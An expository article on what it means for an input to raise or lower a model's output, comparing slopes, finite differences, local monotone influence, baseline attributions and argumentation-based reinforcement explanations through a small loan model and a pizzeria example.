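# Explaining a Model's Output by Which Inputs Raise or Lower It: Local Monotone Influence and Its Counterfactual Meaning

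## What it means to say that an input raises or lowers an output

An explanation of a model's output often describes the direction of an input's effect, which is whether a given change in the input raises or lowers the output. Statisticians also call this the sign of the effect. For example, when a bank's software refuses a loan, the explanation might list a low income as having lowered the score and a long employment record as having raised it. These statements seem to imply that a higher income would have led to a higher score. Whether that follows depends on what "raises" means, and researchers who explain models use the word, or a signed number standing for it, in at least five ways. A model with only twelve possible inputs is enough to show how the five differ.

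### A small loan model

A lender scores applicants on two numbers. Income, I, takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Debt, D, takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The lender subtracts one from the other to get affordability, A = I − D, and the score S equals A, with one exception: when A = 3, the score is 1. (Perhaps the lender distrusts applications that look too good.) These are the scores of all twelve possible applicants:

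| | I = 0 | I = 1 | I = 2 | I = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D = 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D = 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A set of equations like this one is a structural causal model. Rago, Baroni and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation*, describe such a model as having variables whose values come from outside and variables that the model computes, each from its "parents" by an equation. Income and debt come from outside, and a full assignment of values to them is an input. Most writers on classifiers also call each such variable an input, or a feature, as does the discussion here. The model computes affordability and the score. Affordability is an intermediate variable because it stands between the inputs and the output.

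An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes whatever depends on it. For a computed variable, this means replacing its equation with a constant, written do(A = 2) when A is set to 2. For an applicant with I = 1 and D = 0, do(A = 2) changes the score to 2 without changing income or debt. Setting income to 2 gives the same score, because affordability depends on income. "All else held fixed" therefore means that the other inputs and the equations stay fixed, while the variables between income and the score can change. If affordability were also held fixed, income would never affect the score.

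### Attributions and counterfactual explanations

Most statements that an input raises or lowers an output come from two families of explanation. One is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in one output. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME are well-known examples. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every additive method needs a baseline, stated or implicit, against which to measure the present output. The baseline may be a single point, such as an input of all zeros or the population mean, or a distribution of other inputs. Most of these methods divide up the output for the present input minus the output for the baseline. A method satisfies completeness when the shares add up to exactly that difference.

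A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the score was p because certain variables had certain values, and that the score would have been p′ if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though they think several different counterfactuals will often be more useful to the applicant than the single closest one.

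Suppose the lender grants a loan when S is at least 2. The applicant with I = 1 and D = 0 is refused, and "had your income been 2, you would have got the loan" is a correct counterfactual explanation. It identifies one income at which the decision changes but does not establish a direction of influence, since the applicant would also have been refused with an income of 3.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of counterfactual. A sufficient reason supplies new values that change the decision, as the income of 2 does here. A necessary reason is a part of the existing input without which the decision would have been different. For the successful applicant with I = 2 and D = 0, any other income would have meant refusal, so an income of 2 was necessary for the loan. Telling this applicant that income "helped" would still be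 badly misleading if the applicant inferred that a higher income would also be approved.

### Five meanings of "income raises the score"

Let debt be 0 from here on, so that the scores for the four incomes are 0, 1, 2, 1.

The slope at a point is the rate at which the score changes with income there. A slope requires a continuous variable, so we suppose that the lender also accepts incomes between the whole numbers and joins the four scores with straight lines. At I = 1 the slope is +1. The corresponding counterfactual is that, with debt fixed, an arbitrarily small increase in income would have raised the score slightly. The slope doesn't determine the effect of a change of any definite size. For example, extending the slope from I = 1 to I = 3 gives a score of 3, but the lender's equations give 1.

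Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, warn against this use of derivatives. In their illustration, using the tangent to predict the effect of a one-unit change gives an error almost as large as the real change in the prediction. Derivatives work even worse for decision trees, and for the forests and boosted ensembles built from them, because their output changes only in jumps. The slope is zero almost everywhere, even where a modest change in an input would cause a jump.

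Scholbeck and colleagues prefer the forward difference, f(x + h) − f(x). It is the change in the prediction when one feature increases by a chosen step h and the others stay fixed. At I = 1, a step of one raises the score from 1 to 2, and a step of two leaves it at 1. Both results are exact, and neither implies the other. The difference doesn't show how the prediction changes between the two ends, so the two-step comparison gives zero even though the score peaks in the middle. They therefore propose reporting a second number, which measures how far the prediction departs from a straight line between the two points. A finite step also raises practical problems that a slope seems to avoid. The numerical size of the step depends on the units (one kilogram is a thousand grams), and a long step may land in a region where the model had little or no training data and its output means little.

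A claim about a small interval means that, with debt fixed, any rise in income up to a stated size r would have raised the score, and any fall up to r would have lowered it. At I = 1 the claim is true for r = 1 but false for r = 2, because a rise of 2 leaves the score unchanged. The claim must state r because a positive slope does not determine it. At I = 1.9 the slope is still +1, but a rise of 0.4 takes income past the peak to 2.3, where the score is 1.7, down from 1.9.

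Local monotone influence covers changes of any size, comparing the present value with every other value the variable can take. Positive influence means that, with all else fixed, no higher income would have given this applicant a lower score than the present one, and no lower income a higher score. Rago and colleagues base their "support" and "attack" labels on such comparisons, adding a condition that at least one change has some effect. At I = 1, where the score is 1, the influence is positive: an income of 0 gives 0, an income of 2 gives 2, and an income of 3 gives 1, which is no worse than the present score. The applicant can conclude that a higher income would not have lowered the score, but not that more income is always better, because moving from 2 to 3 loses a point. That loss does not contradict positive influence at I = 1, which compares the alternatives only with the present income,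 not with each other.

At I = 2, any change in income, up or down, lowers the score, so neither form of the statement holds. Neither form holds at I = 3, because lowering income by one step raises the score to 2, lowering it by two steps leaves the score at 1, and lowering it by three steps reduces the score to 0. Income affects both applicants' scores, but not in a consistent direction when the comparison covers all income values.

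A model is monotone in income if raising income never lowers the score, whatever the applicant's present income and debt. In the rows for D = 1 and D = 2, the score rises with income throughout. In the row for D = 0 it falls at the last cell, so the model as a whole is not monotone, although the claim holds for every applicant with some debt. Where the claim holds, a reader can compare any two incomes at the same level of debt without knowing the applicant's present income or debt, which a local claim does not allow.

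An average effect over applicants does not support a claim about every applicant. Raising I by one step raises the score by 1 at I = 1 and lowers it by 1 at I = 2, so the average effect over one applicant of each kind is zero. Scholbeck and colleagues object to summary averages partly because effects of opposite sign cancel and suggest that a feature has no influence. They present averages alongside individual conditional expectation curves, each of which plots the prediction for one case against all values of a feature. The list 0, 1, 2, 1 is such a curve for an applicant without debt, and it is enough to judge the slope, the interval claim and the local monotone influence for that applicant.

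The remaining meaning is a contribution relative to a baseline. Let the baseline be the average score over the four incomes, with debt still 0. That average is 1. Only income differs from the baseline, so it receives the whole difference between the present score and 1, which is −1, 0, +1 and 0 for the four incomes in order. Income gets zero at I = 3, although one step down would raise the score, and +1 at I = 2, although every change would lower it. This is not a contradiction, because a contribution measures how much the score would fall on average if incomes from the baseline replaced the present one, with debt held fixed. A positive contribution means that the present income scores higher than the baseline, but a higher income might not score higher still. Even if the score rose in a straight line with income, an income below the average would receive a negative contribution, although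 each additional pound would raise the score.

The number also depends on the baseline, even when the lender's equations stay the same. For the applicant at I = 3, comparison with an income of 0 gives +1, comparison with the average gives 0, and comparison with an income of 2 gives −1.

When several inputs differ from the baseline at once, a method also needs a rule for dividing the difference in output among them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a common rule for credit scores, the baseline Shapley value. It starts from a reference applicant, swaps in the real applicant's values one group at a time, and averages each group's increment over all possible orders. Suppose the reference has I = 1 and D = 1, with a score of 0, and the applicant has I = 3 and D = 0, with a score of 1. Changing income first adds 2, and changing debt then subtracts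 1. Changing debt first adds 1, and changing income then adds nothing. The averages are +1 for income and 0 for debt, which sum to the difference of 1, as completeness requires. Debt's average is 0 because its gain and loss cancel, but at the applicant's actual income, restoring the reference debt would raise the score from 1 to 2.

This zero violates a requirement that *Dimensions of Power* (2026) calls counterfactuality: the sign of a feature's score should match the change that results from removing only that feature from the full set. Even a method that met this requirement would show only which way the output moves when the feature goes from its present value to its baseline value.

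For an applicant without debt, the verdicts on income come out as follows.

| Meaning of "raises" | Change to income | I = 1 | I = 2 | I = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | arbitrarily small | +1 | none (a corner) | −1 (from the left) |
| Small interval | anything up to one step | raises | no direction | lowers |
| Local monotone influence | to any other value | never lowers | no direction | no direction |
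| Monotone model | between any two values, at any debt | false | false | false |
| Contribution | replacement by the average over all four incomes | 0 | +1 | 0 |

### Which meaning the law uses

Credit law contains examples of more than one of these meanings. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit to a consumer must state its principal reasons, a requirement that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act, is published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). It accepts various methods of choosing the reasons and describes two. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants at or just above the passing score, or furthest below the average of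 all applicants. Both methods measure contributions relative to a baseline, and they differ only in the baseline. Mathematics does not settle which one to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* tries two ways of selecting reference applicants and notes that neither follows from the Shapley rule.

Under the same interpretation, the notice does not even have to state a direction. A lender may write "length of residence" instead of the more helpful "too short a period of residence".

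European law leans towards explaining a decision by how changes in the data would have altered it. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy the customer's right to an explanation. It added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in the personal data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual about finite changes, which a list of shortfalls from an average does not provide. For example, the applicant at I = 3 has no shortfall in income from the average over the four incomes, but would have scored higher with a lower income.

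### Claims about the model and claims about the world

All five meanings concern what the lender's equations return when somebody changes an input. This is easily confused with the claim that applicants with higher incomes have higher scores. Three applicants with (I, D) equal to (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2) all score 1, so income and score are unrelated across the group. Yet with debt fixed, a lower income would have lowered each applicant's score, and an income one step higher would have raised the scores of the two who could earn more.

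*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates such claims using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations in observed data. The second covers the effects of interventions, often averaged over many cases. The third covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether changing one thing would have changed the output for this input. Evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on the next. Getting the evidence for each rung is trivial for the loan model, because anyone can rerun its equations for any applicant. It is harder when the variable is a pattern of activity inside a large network, where researchers may disagree about what the variable is.

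A counterfactual can be true of a model and still wrongly predict what would happen to a person. Wachter and colleagues compare a counterfactual explanation to a report of what someone believes and why, and a belief need not reflect reality. If a scoring system treated Capricorns as more trustworthy, "had you been a Capricorn, you would have got the loan" would be true of the system even if Capricorns were no more trustworthy than anyone else. Establishing that counterfactual requires no knowledge of causes in the world.

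Such knowledge is necessary when the applicant wants recourse, meaning changes they could make to turn a refusal into an acceptance. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) contrasts the usual view, in which each input feature of a fixed classifier can be changed separately, with one in which the features affect each other.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses a loan application to show the difference between changing one input while holding the others fixed and letting the others respond. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. If the balance stays fixed, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000. But if people in the applicant's position save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to reach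 the threshold. The lender's formula is enough to calculate the first figure, but predicting what would happen if the applicant's salary actually rose also requires a structural causal model of salaries and savings, which nobody can read off the lender's software.

In that example, the real outcome is better than the model alone suggests, but it can also be worse. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features a counterfactual explanation names will in general produce the input it describes only if those features have no effects on the others. For the applicant with I = 1 and D = 0, one more step of income, with debt fixed, raises the score from 1 to 2. But if the better salary comes with a move to the city and a car loan, debt also rises by one step, so affordability and the score both stay at 1.

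## Definitions and proofs: explanations that guarantee a direction

Rago and colleagues designed reinforcement explanations, in which every stated direction is a local monotone influence, so a reader can rely on it for changes of any size. A reinforcement explanation is a graph whose nodes are the variables of a structural causal model and whose arrows are labelled "support" or "attack". The rule for assigning the labels comes from research on argumentation, where the two words describe relations between arguments in a debate.

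### A principle about arguments, turned round

Researchers in computational argumentation model a debate as a graph. Each node is an argument, and each arrow shows that one argument attacks or supports another. In the weighted version, every argument starts with a strength between 0 and 1, which might represent the certainty of its premises or the reliability of its source. A formula called a gradual semantics computes each argument's final strength from its initial strength and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters.

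Many formulas could do this, so researchers propose principles that a reasonable one should satisfy. Amgoud and Ben-Naim list twelve in *Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2018). One of them, bi-variate reinforcement, compares two arguments, a and b, that start with equal strength and have the same attackers and supporters, apart from one attacker and one supporter each. If a's own attacker is no stronger than b's, and a's own supporter is no weaker than b's, then a must end up at least as strong as b. A strict version requires a to end up stronger if its own attacker is weaker or its own supporter is stronger, with some exceptions at the ends of the scale. Some formulas, such as DF-QuAD, fail the strict version. Under DF-QuAD, once one attacker has strength 1, making the others stronger has no effect.

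In argumentation, the arrows already have labels, and the principle tests the formula, which can violate it. Rago and colleagues start with a structural causal model, which supplies values for all its variables but no labels for its arrows. They treat these values as if a gradual semantics had produced them, and they label an arrow only if the values respond to changes as reinforcement requires. For one input at a time, they compare a variable before and after an intervention, rather than comparing two arguments in the same graph. Every reinforcement explanation satisfies the principle, because an arrow that fails the test gets no label.

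### From equations to labels

The construction begins with the influence graph, which has an arrow from each parent to each variable computed from it. In the loan model, arrows run from income to affordability, from debt to affordability, and from affordability to the score. The graph is the same for every applicant. It shows which variables depend on which, but not whether raising one raises or lowers another.

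Next comes what Rago and colleagues call an explanation mould. This is a set of yes-or-no conditions, one for each kind of label, which anyone can check for a given input and a given arrow. They allow for many different moulds. The reinforcement mould has one condition for support and one for attack, and each has three parts. A parent W₁ supports a variable W₂, for the present input, if:

1. setting W₁ to any higher value would raise W₂ or leave it unchanged;
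2. setting W₁ to any lower value would lower W₂ or leave it unchanged;
3. at least one of these changes would actually move W₂.

An attack is defined the same way, except that "raise" and "lower" are swapped in the effect on W₂. Parts 1 and 2 express local monotone influence. Part 3 excludes parents that make no difference.

Finally, the explanation keeps only the arrows that pass one of the two tests. Whoever draws the graph may also leave out variables that the reader doesn't need.

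Checking an arrow means rerunning the equations for every alternative value of the parent. Affordability has six possible values in the loan model, so checking its arrow to the score takes five reruns. For a continuous variable, no finite number of reruns is enough, so one has to reason about the equation itself. The values also need an order, so the method doesn't apply directly to a variable such as occupation. If only some of the values can be ranked against each other, the label guarantees nothing about a switch to a value that is neither above nor below the current one.

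### The pizzeria

Rago and colleagues illustrate the method with a group of people deciding whether to enter a pizzeria. U₁ is 1 if the menu spells "margherita" correctly, unlike the drink, and U₂ is 1 if there is pineapple on the pizzas. The group judges the place to be genuinely Italian (V₁ = 1) if the spelling is right and there is no pineapple, so V₁ = U₁ and not U₂. They go in (V₂ = 1) if they judge it to be Italian, so V₂ = V₁. Applying the definition to all four inputs gives these labels:

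| Spelling correct, U₁ | Pineapple, U₂ | Italian, V₁ | Enter, V₂ | U₁ → V₁ | U₂ → V₁ | V₁ → V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | support | attack | support |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none | attack | support |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | support | none | support |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none | none | support |

When the spelling is right and there is no pineapple, changing either input would change the verdict, so both have a labelled arrow. When the spelling is right but there is pineapple, the pineapple already determines the verdict, so misspelling the menu would not change it and only the arrow from pineapple remains. When the spelling is wrong and there is no pineapple, only the arrow from spelling remains.

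The labels describe variables, not their current values. In the third row, U₁ "supports" the verdict that the pizzeria is Italian even though the menu contains a spelling mistake. The label means that correcting the spelling would raise V₁, not that the mistake counts in the restaurant's favour. Likewise, pineapple "attacks" the verdict in the first row, although there is none on the menu.

In the last row, the pizzeria fails on both spelling and pineapple. Correcting only the spelling or removing only the pineapple would not change the group's judgement, so neither input passes part 3 and the explanation has no input arrow. A reader learns that the group stayed outside because they judged the place not to be Italian, but not why they judged it so. The decision is overdetermined, meaning that there was more than one sufficient reason for it. Rago and colleagues accept this limit and do not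 intend the method for cases where only several changes together have an effect.

Widening the search to sets of inputs solves this case. Amgoud and Cooper allow a necessary reason to contain several features, provided that changing all of them, in any way, changes the decision. In the last row, the spelling mistake and the pineapple together form such a reason, because reversing both gets the group in. But some decisions have no necessary reason even under this definition. In their example, a classifier recommends an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity, and it sends a friend who likes reading to the cinema on a freezing day. The recommendation would change to the beach in hot weather but stay the same in mild weather, and it would change to the mountains if the friend liked skiing but not if they liked climbing. Changing both features doesn't guarantee a new recommendation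 either, so this decision has no necessary reason. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can return an explanation for every input if each explanation must be a part of the input whose change is certain to alter the decision.

### What the definition guarantees

Rago and colleagues prove several results that hold for every model with ordered values. There is exactly one reinforcement explanation for a given model, input and choice of variables. Its arrows never form a cycle, because the model has none. Labels appear only on arrows of the influence graph, a property they call relevance, so a variable is never labelled as supporting or attacking something that doesn't depend on it directly. No arrow is both a support and an attack. If one were, a higher value of the parent could neither lower nor raise the target, and the same would hold for a lower value. No change to the parent would then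 affect the target, which contradicts part 3.

The central result, bipolar reinforcement, is that raising a supporter never lowers its target, and raising an attacker never raises its target. Likewise, lowering a supporter never raises the target, and lowering an attacker never lowers it. The result follows directly from the definition, which requires checking every alternative value. A method that tried only a few values could miss an exception.

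When all variables take only the values 0 and 1, every change of a supporter or attacker changes its target. Suppose that W₁ is 0 and attacks W₂. Part 3 requires at least one change of W₁ to change W₂, and the only available change is to 1, so that change must lower W₂. The other three cases, an attacker at 1 and a supporter at 0 or 1, work the same way. The proof requires only W₁ to be binary, so W₂ could have more than two values. The converse also holds when both are binary. If changing W₁ changes W₂, that single comparison fixes the direction, so the arrow gets a label. A missing label in a binary model therefore means that changing that parent alone would have no effect.

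A binary variable also has the same value as its supporters and the opposite value from its attackers. If an attacker and its target were both 1, lowering the attacker would have to raise the target above 1, which is impossible. If both were 0, raising the attacker would have to lower the target below 0. Similar reasoning applies to supporters.

From this, Rago and colleagues derive a property they call coherence for the set of all variables with the value 1. No variable in the set attacks another, either directly or through a chain of supports with an attack at its start or end. Nor do two variables in the set act on a third in opposite ways, one through a chain of supports alone and the other through a chain with an attack at its start or end.

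*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) also relies on conflict-free sets of arguments. In its medical example, young age attacks the claim that high blood pressure is the main concern, and a sedentary lifestyle supports it. The method selects features using semi-stable semantics, a rule for picking sets of arguments that don't attack one another and can answer attacks from outside, while leaving as few arguments as possible undecided. The consistency of such a set is a different property from the one that part 1 and part 2 guarantee, because knowing that a set of features is consistent doesn't tell a patient what would happen to the diagnosis if one of them changed.

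### The loan model

In the loan model, A = I − D, so income supports affordability and debt attacks it for all twelve applicants. The arrow from affordability to the score follows the same pattern as income without debt. It is a support at A = 1, even though the score falls between A = 2 and A = 3, and there is no arrow at A = 2 or A = 3.

This case shows that the result about binary variables doesn't extend to variables with more than two values. Affordability is a supporter at A = 1, but raising it to 3 doesn't change the score. For such variables, a label guarantees that some change will affect the score, but a particular change may have no effect.

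The explanation has this arrow for nine of the twelve applicants but not for the other three. In the pizzeria, an arrow was missing because no single change had an effect. For these three applicants, changes do have effects, but not all in the same direction. A reader who sees only the graph can't tell which of these reasons explains a missing arrow.

An input can also have a local monotone influence that the graph doesn't show. The applicant with I = 3 and D = 1 has an affordability of 2, so the graph has no arrow from affordability to the score. But income has a positive local monotone influence on this applicant's score, because income can't rise any further and every lower income gives a lower score. The graph omits this influence because affordability could still rise to 3 if the applicant repaid the debt.

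"Local" means that a label applies to the present case. The label covers changes of any size, so a single exception removes it, even one far from the present value.

The label also covers both the parent's direct effect on its target and its effects through other variables. Suppose a different lender computes the score as S = I − D, and debt in its model is always twice income, so D = 2I. Income then affects the score both directly and through debt. Raising income by one raises debt by two, so the score falls by one. The arrow from income to the score is therefore labeled "attack", although income has a plus sign in the equation for the score. If debt rose by exactly as much as income, the two effects would cancel and the arrow would disappear.

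Readers need to know which variables the explanation allows to respond. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that an explanation should list the variables on which nobody may intervene if it is to remain valid. His example uses the lender from the previous section, who requires salary plus five times savings to exceed $225,000. Savings equal 30 per cent of income plus an initial deposit. An income of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000 give savings of $40,000 and a total of $250,000, which is enough. But an applicant told that this income and deposit suffice might spend $20,000 of the savings, and the total would drop to $150,000. Beckers therefore requires that nobody intervene on savings. Holding savings fixed would break this requirement, because it is itself an intervention. Similarly, the "attack" label in the model with D = 2I is correct as long as nobody intervenes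 on debt. If an applicant earned more but kept debt at its old level, the score would rise.

### Scores for the contribution of an argument

A graph of supports and attacks doesn't show how strong each influence is. Argumentation researchers have tried to measure this with numerical scores and have worked out which guarantees each kind of score can offer. In *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024) compare four scores for how much one argument contributes to the final strength of another, which they call the topic. They analyze only graphs without cycles, under five gradual semantics, including DF-QuAD.

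In one of their examples, argument b attacks the topic a, argument c supports b, and all three start at 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, c raises b to 0.75, and b then lowers a to 0.125. The contribution of b to a depends on the score:

- The removal score is a's final strength minus the final strength it would have without b, which is 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375.
- The intrinsic removal score first deletes the arrows that point to b, so that b gets no credit for c's help. It is −0.25.
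- The Shapley score averages the effect of removing b over all the smaller graphs that contain a and b. It is −0.3125.
- The gradient score is the slope of a's final strength with respect to b's initial strength. It is −0.25.

All four numbers are negative, as expected for an attacker. In larger graphs the signs can differ, and two of the principles that Kampik and colleagues propose concern the sign. Counterfactuality, introduced earlier for feature scores, requires the sign to match the effect of removing the contributor. Local faithfulness requires that, if the score is positive, any small enough rise in the contributor's initial strength strengthens the topic and any small enough fall weakens it. If the score is negative, the reverse must hold. A score of zero guarantees no direction, since the contributor may have no effect or its effect may change direction at that point.

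A further principle, quantitative contribution existence, is the counterpart of completeness: the scores must add up to the difference between the topic's initial and final strength. The results are the same for all five semantics:

| Score | Local faithfulness | Counterfactuality | Scores add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | no | yes | no |
| Intrinsic removal | no | no | no |
| Shapley | no | no | yes |
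| Gradient | yes | no | no |

The two "yes" entries for direction follow almost directly from the definitions. The removal score is the effect of removal, so its sign always matches the direction of that effect. The gradient is the slope, and the error in using a slope to predict a change shrinks faster than the change itself, so for small enough changes the slope and the effect must have the same sign.

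No score can satisfy both principles. Kampik and colleagues show this with an argument e that affects the topic a only through three other arguments, b, c and d, each with an initial strength of 0. Argument e supports all three, b supports a, and c and d attack a. If e has strength x, so do b, c and d. DF-QuAD combines the two attackers into (1 − x)² and the supporter into 1 − x, and the difference is −x(1 − x). With an initial strength of 0.5, the topic's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5x(1 − x). This is 0.5 when x = 0, falls to 0.375 when x = 0.5, and returns to 0.5 when x = 1.

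Now let x = 0.6, which puts the topic at 0.38. Removing e would raise the topic to 0.5, so the removal score is −0.12 and only a negative score satisfies counterfactuality. But the slope at 0.6 is +0.1, so a small rise in e strengthens the topic, and a negative score would violate local faithfulness. Both scores are correct for the change they measure. A small reduction in e would weaken the topic, though a reader who sees only a minus sign might expect it to strengthen the topic.

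Kampik and colleagues also consider strong faithfulness, which requires the sign to be right for changes of every size. This is close to the guarantee behind a reinforcement explanation, but they reject it as too demanding for graphs in general. In the example, at x = 0.6, lowering e slightly weakens the topic but lowering it to zero strengthens it, so any score, whether positive, negative or zero, is wrong about some change. Rago and colleagues' method keeps its guarantee for changes of every size because it can leave out the arrow in such cases, whereas a scoring method must still assign a number.

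These counterexamples prove that the signs can conflict, but not that they usually do. Some of the differences are tiny. In one DF-QuAD graph, for example, an argument has a Shapley score of about +0.002 and a removal score of about −0.011. In a case study of film ratings, the four scores agree in sign on each of five criteria. Writing counts against the film, while directing and acting count for it. However, the scores disagree about magnitude. Writing has the smallest contribution of the five by the removal score (−0.0042) but the largest by the gradient score (−0.21).

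### Several changes at once

The overdetermined pizzeria has a close parallel among weighted arguments. Suppose two attackers of strength 1 both attack a topic that starts at 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, either attacker alone would reduce the topic's strength to 0, so removing one changes nothing while the other remains. Both therefore have a removal score of zero, and Kampik and colleagues show that their gradient scores are also zero. Neither method attributes any of the topic's lost strength to either attacker. The Shapley score gives each attacker −0.25 because it also considers graphs in which the other is absent. That is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but it does not describe the present graph, where removing a single attacker would change nothing.

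In *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles*, Naudot, Brännström and colleagues (2025) extend the four scores to sets of arguments. Removing both attackers together restores the topic to 0.5, so the pair has a removal score of −0.5. They also found that a set's score can differ in sign from its members' scores. In one graph, two arguments each have a negative removal score, but the pair has a positive one. They call a score consistent if such reversals never happen, and show that the removal, intrinsic removal and Shapley scores are not consistent. Their version of the gradient score is consistent, but only because it takes the largest slope among the members and never measures the effect of changing them together.

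The same reversal can occur in a reinforcement explanation. For example, a patient might get no relief without medicine, two units of relief from either of two drugs alone, and one unit from both together, because the drugs interfere. For a patient taking both, each drug is correctly labelled as attacking relief, since stopping either one would increase it. But stopping both would leave the patient with no relief. Each label covers changes to only one variable, so predicting the effect of changing both requires further knowledge of the equations.

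Two other recent papers use sets of changes as the unit of explanation. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) explains how conclusions shift after someone edits a weighted graph, and it separates sets of arguments that are sufficient to explain the shift from sets that are necessary. In one example, two arguments are each sufficient but neither is necessary, as with the spelling mistake and the pineapple. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) is named after the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither of the pizzeria's two faults passes that test. The paper defines interventions on unweighted argumentation graphs that can set the status of several arguments at once. It draws on theories of actual causation, which philosophers and computer scientists developed partly for overdetermined cases. It also allows cycles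 of attack, so a graph can have several solutions and a counterfactual can have more than one answer.

### When a slope is enough

A slope guarantees a direction only near the current value, and checking every alternative value is laborious. Kampik and colleagues suggest that the slope would be enough if effects were monotonic. An argument has a monotonic effect on the topic if, across all starting points, raising its initial strength either never lowers the topic's final strength or never raises it. Kampik and colleagues conjecture that the gradient score satisfies strong faithfulness in graphs where every argument has a monotonic effect on every other.

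This is easy to prove for positive and negative scores. If the slope is positive, a small rise in the argument's strength makes the topic stronger, and a monotonic effect means that a further rise can't undo the gain. Likewise, a small fall makes the topic weaker, and a further fall can't undo the loss. The proof for negative slopes is the same, with the effects on the topic reversed.

For scores of zero, however, the conjecture is false as stated. Under the quadratic energy semantics, one of the five, an attacker of strength s reduces a topic that starts at 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5s²/(1 + s²). If the attacker starts at 0, the slope is zero, so strong faithfulness would require that no change in the attacker has any effect. But raising the attacker's strength to 1 halves the topic's strength to 0.25. So even when effects are monotonic, a variable with a slope of zero can still matter.

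Using the slope this way requires knowing that the effect is monotonic. Kampik and colleagues speculate that the shape of the graph may be enough to tell. An argument might have a monotonic effect whenever all its routes to the topic work in the same direction, counting an attack on an attacker as support. All five criteria in the film example meet this condition, but argument e does not, because it supports the topic through b and attacks it through c and d.

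## Theory of monotone models: when directions combine and what they make possible

Each label in a reinforcement explanation covers one arrow, but readers usually want to know how an input affects the output, which may be several arrows away. Multiplying and adding the labels along the way gives the right answer only under certain conditions. Artificial intelligence researchers began working out these conditions in the 1980s, for networks in which each link has the same direction of influence in every case. With such models, some explanations also need much less computation.

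### Rules for combining signs

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain variables, each with a table that gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Experts often cannot supply the many numbers these tables require, so the computer scientist Michael Wellman proposed qualitative probabilistic networks, which replace the tables with a sign on each arrow. The standard reference is *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990).

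Liu and Wellman (1998), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, restate the definition. X positively influences Z if raising X shifts the whole distribution of Z upwards, or leaves it unchanged, whatever the values of Z's other parents. Let F(z | x, y) be the probability that Z is at most z when X = x and the other parents have the values y. Then for every x′ > x, every z and every y,

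F(z | x′, y) ≤ F(z | x, y).

In other words, for any threshold, a higher X never makes Z less likely to exceed it. A higher average for Z would not be enough, because the average can rise while the worst outcome also becomes more likely. For a negative influence, the inequality is reversed. If neither inequality holds throughout, for example because X raises Z in one context and lowers it in another, the arrow gets a question mark.

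Signs along a chain multiply, and signs of parallel paths add:

| First sign | Second sign | In a chain | On parallel paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + |
| + | − | − | ? |
| − | − | + | − |
| + | 0 | 0 | + |
| − | 0 | 0 | − |
| + or − | ? | ? | ? |
| 0 | ? | 0 | ? |

The rule for chains is easy to prove when the variables are either true or false. Suppose that A affects C only through B. Rearranging the equations that Wellman gives in an early paper, *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, yields

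Pr(C | A) − Pr(C | not A) = [Pr(B | A) − Pr(B | not A)] × [Pr(C | B) − Pr(C | not B)].

If neither bracket is negative, the product isn't either. This holds for any fixed values of the other parents of B and C, because both signs hold in every context. Wellman (1987), in *Probabilistic Semantics for Qualitative Influences*, showed that this strict definition is also necessary for chaining signs, given some basic requirements on what an influence should mean.

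Signs alone can rule out many of the options in a decision. In one of Wellman's examples, a doctor must decide whether to test for a disease and whether to treat it, and both the test and the treatment carry risks. The signs rule out five of the eight possible strategies, including testing the patient and then ignoring the result. The doctor needs numbers to choose among the remaining three, which are to do nothing, to treat without testing, and to test and treat only if the result is positive.

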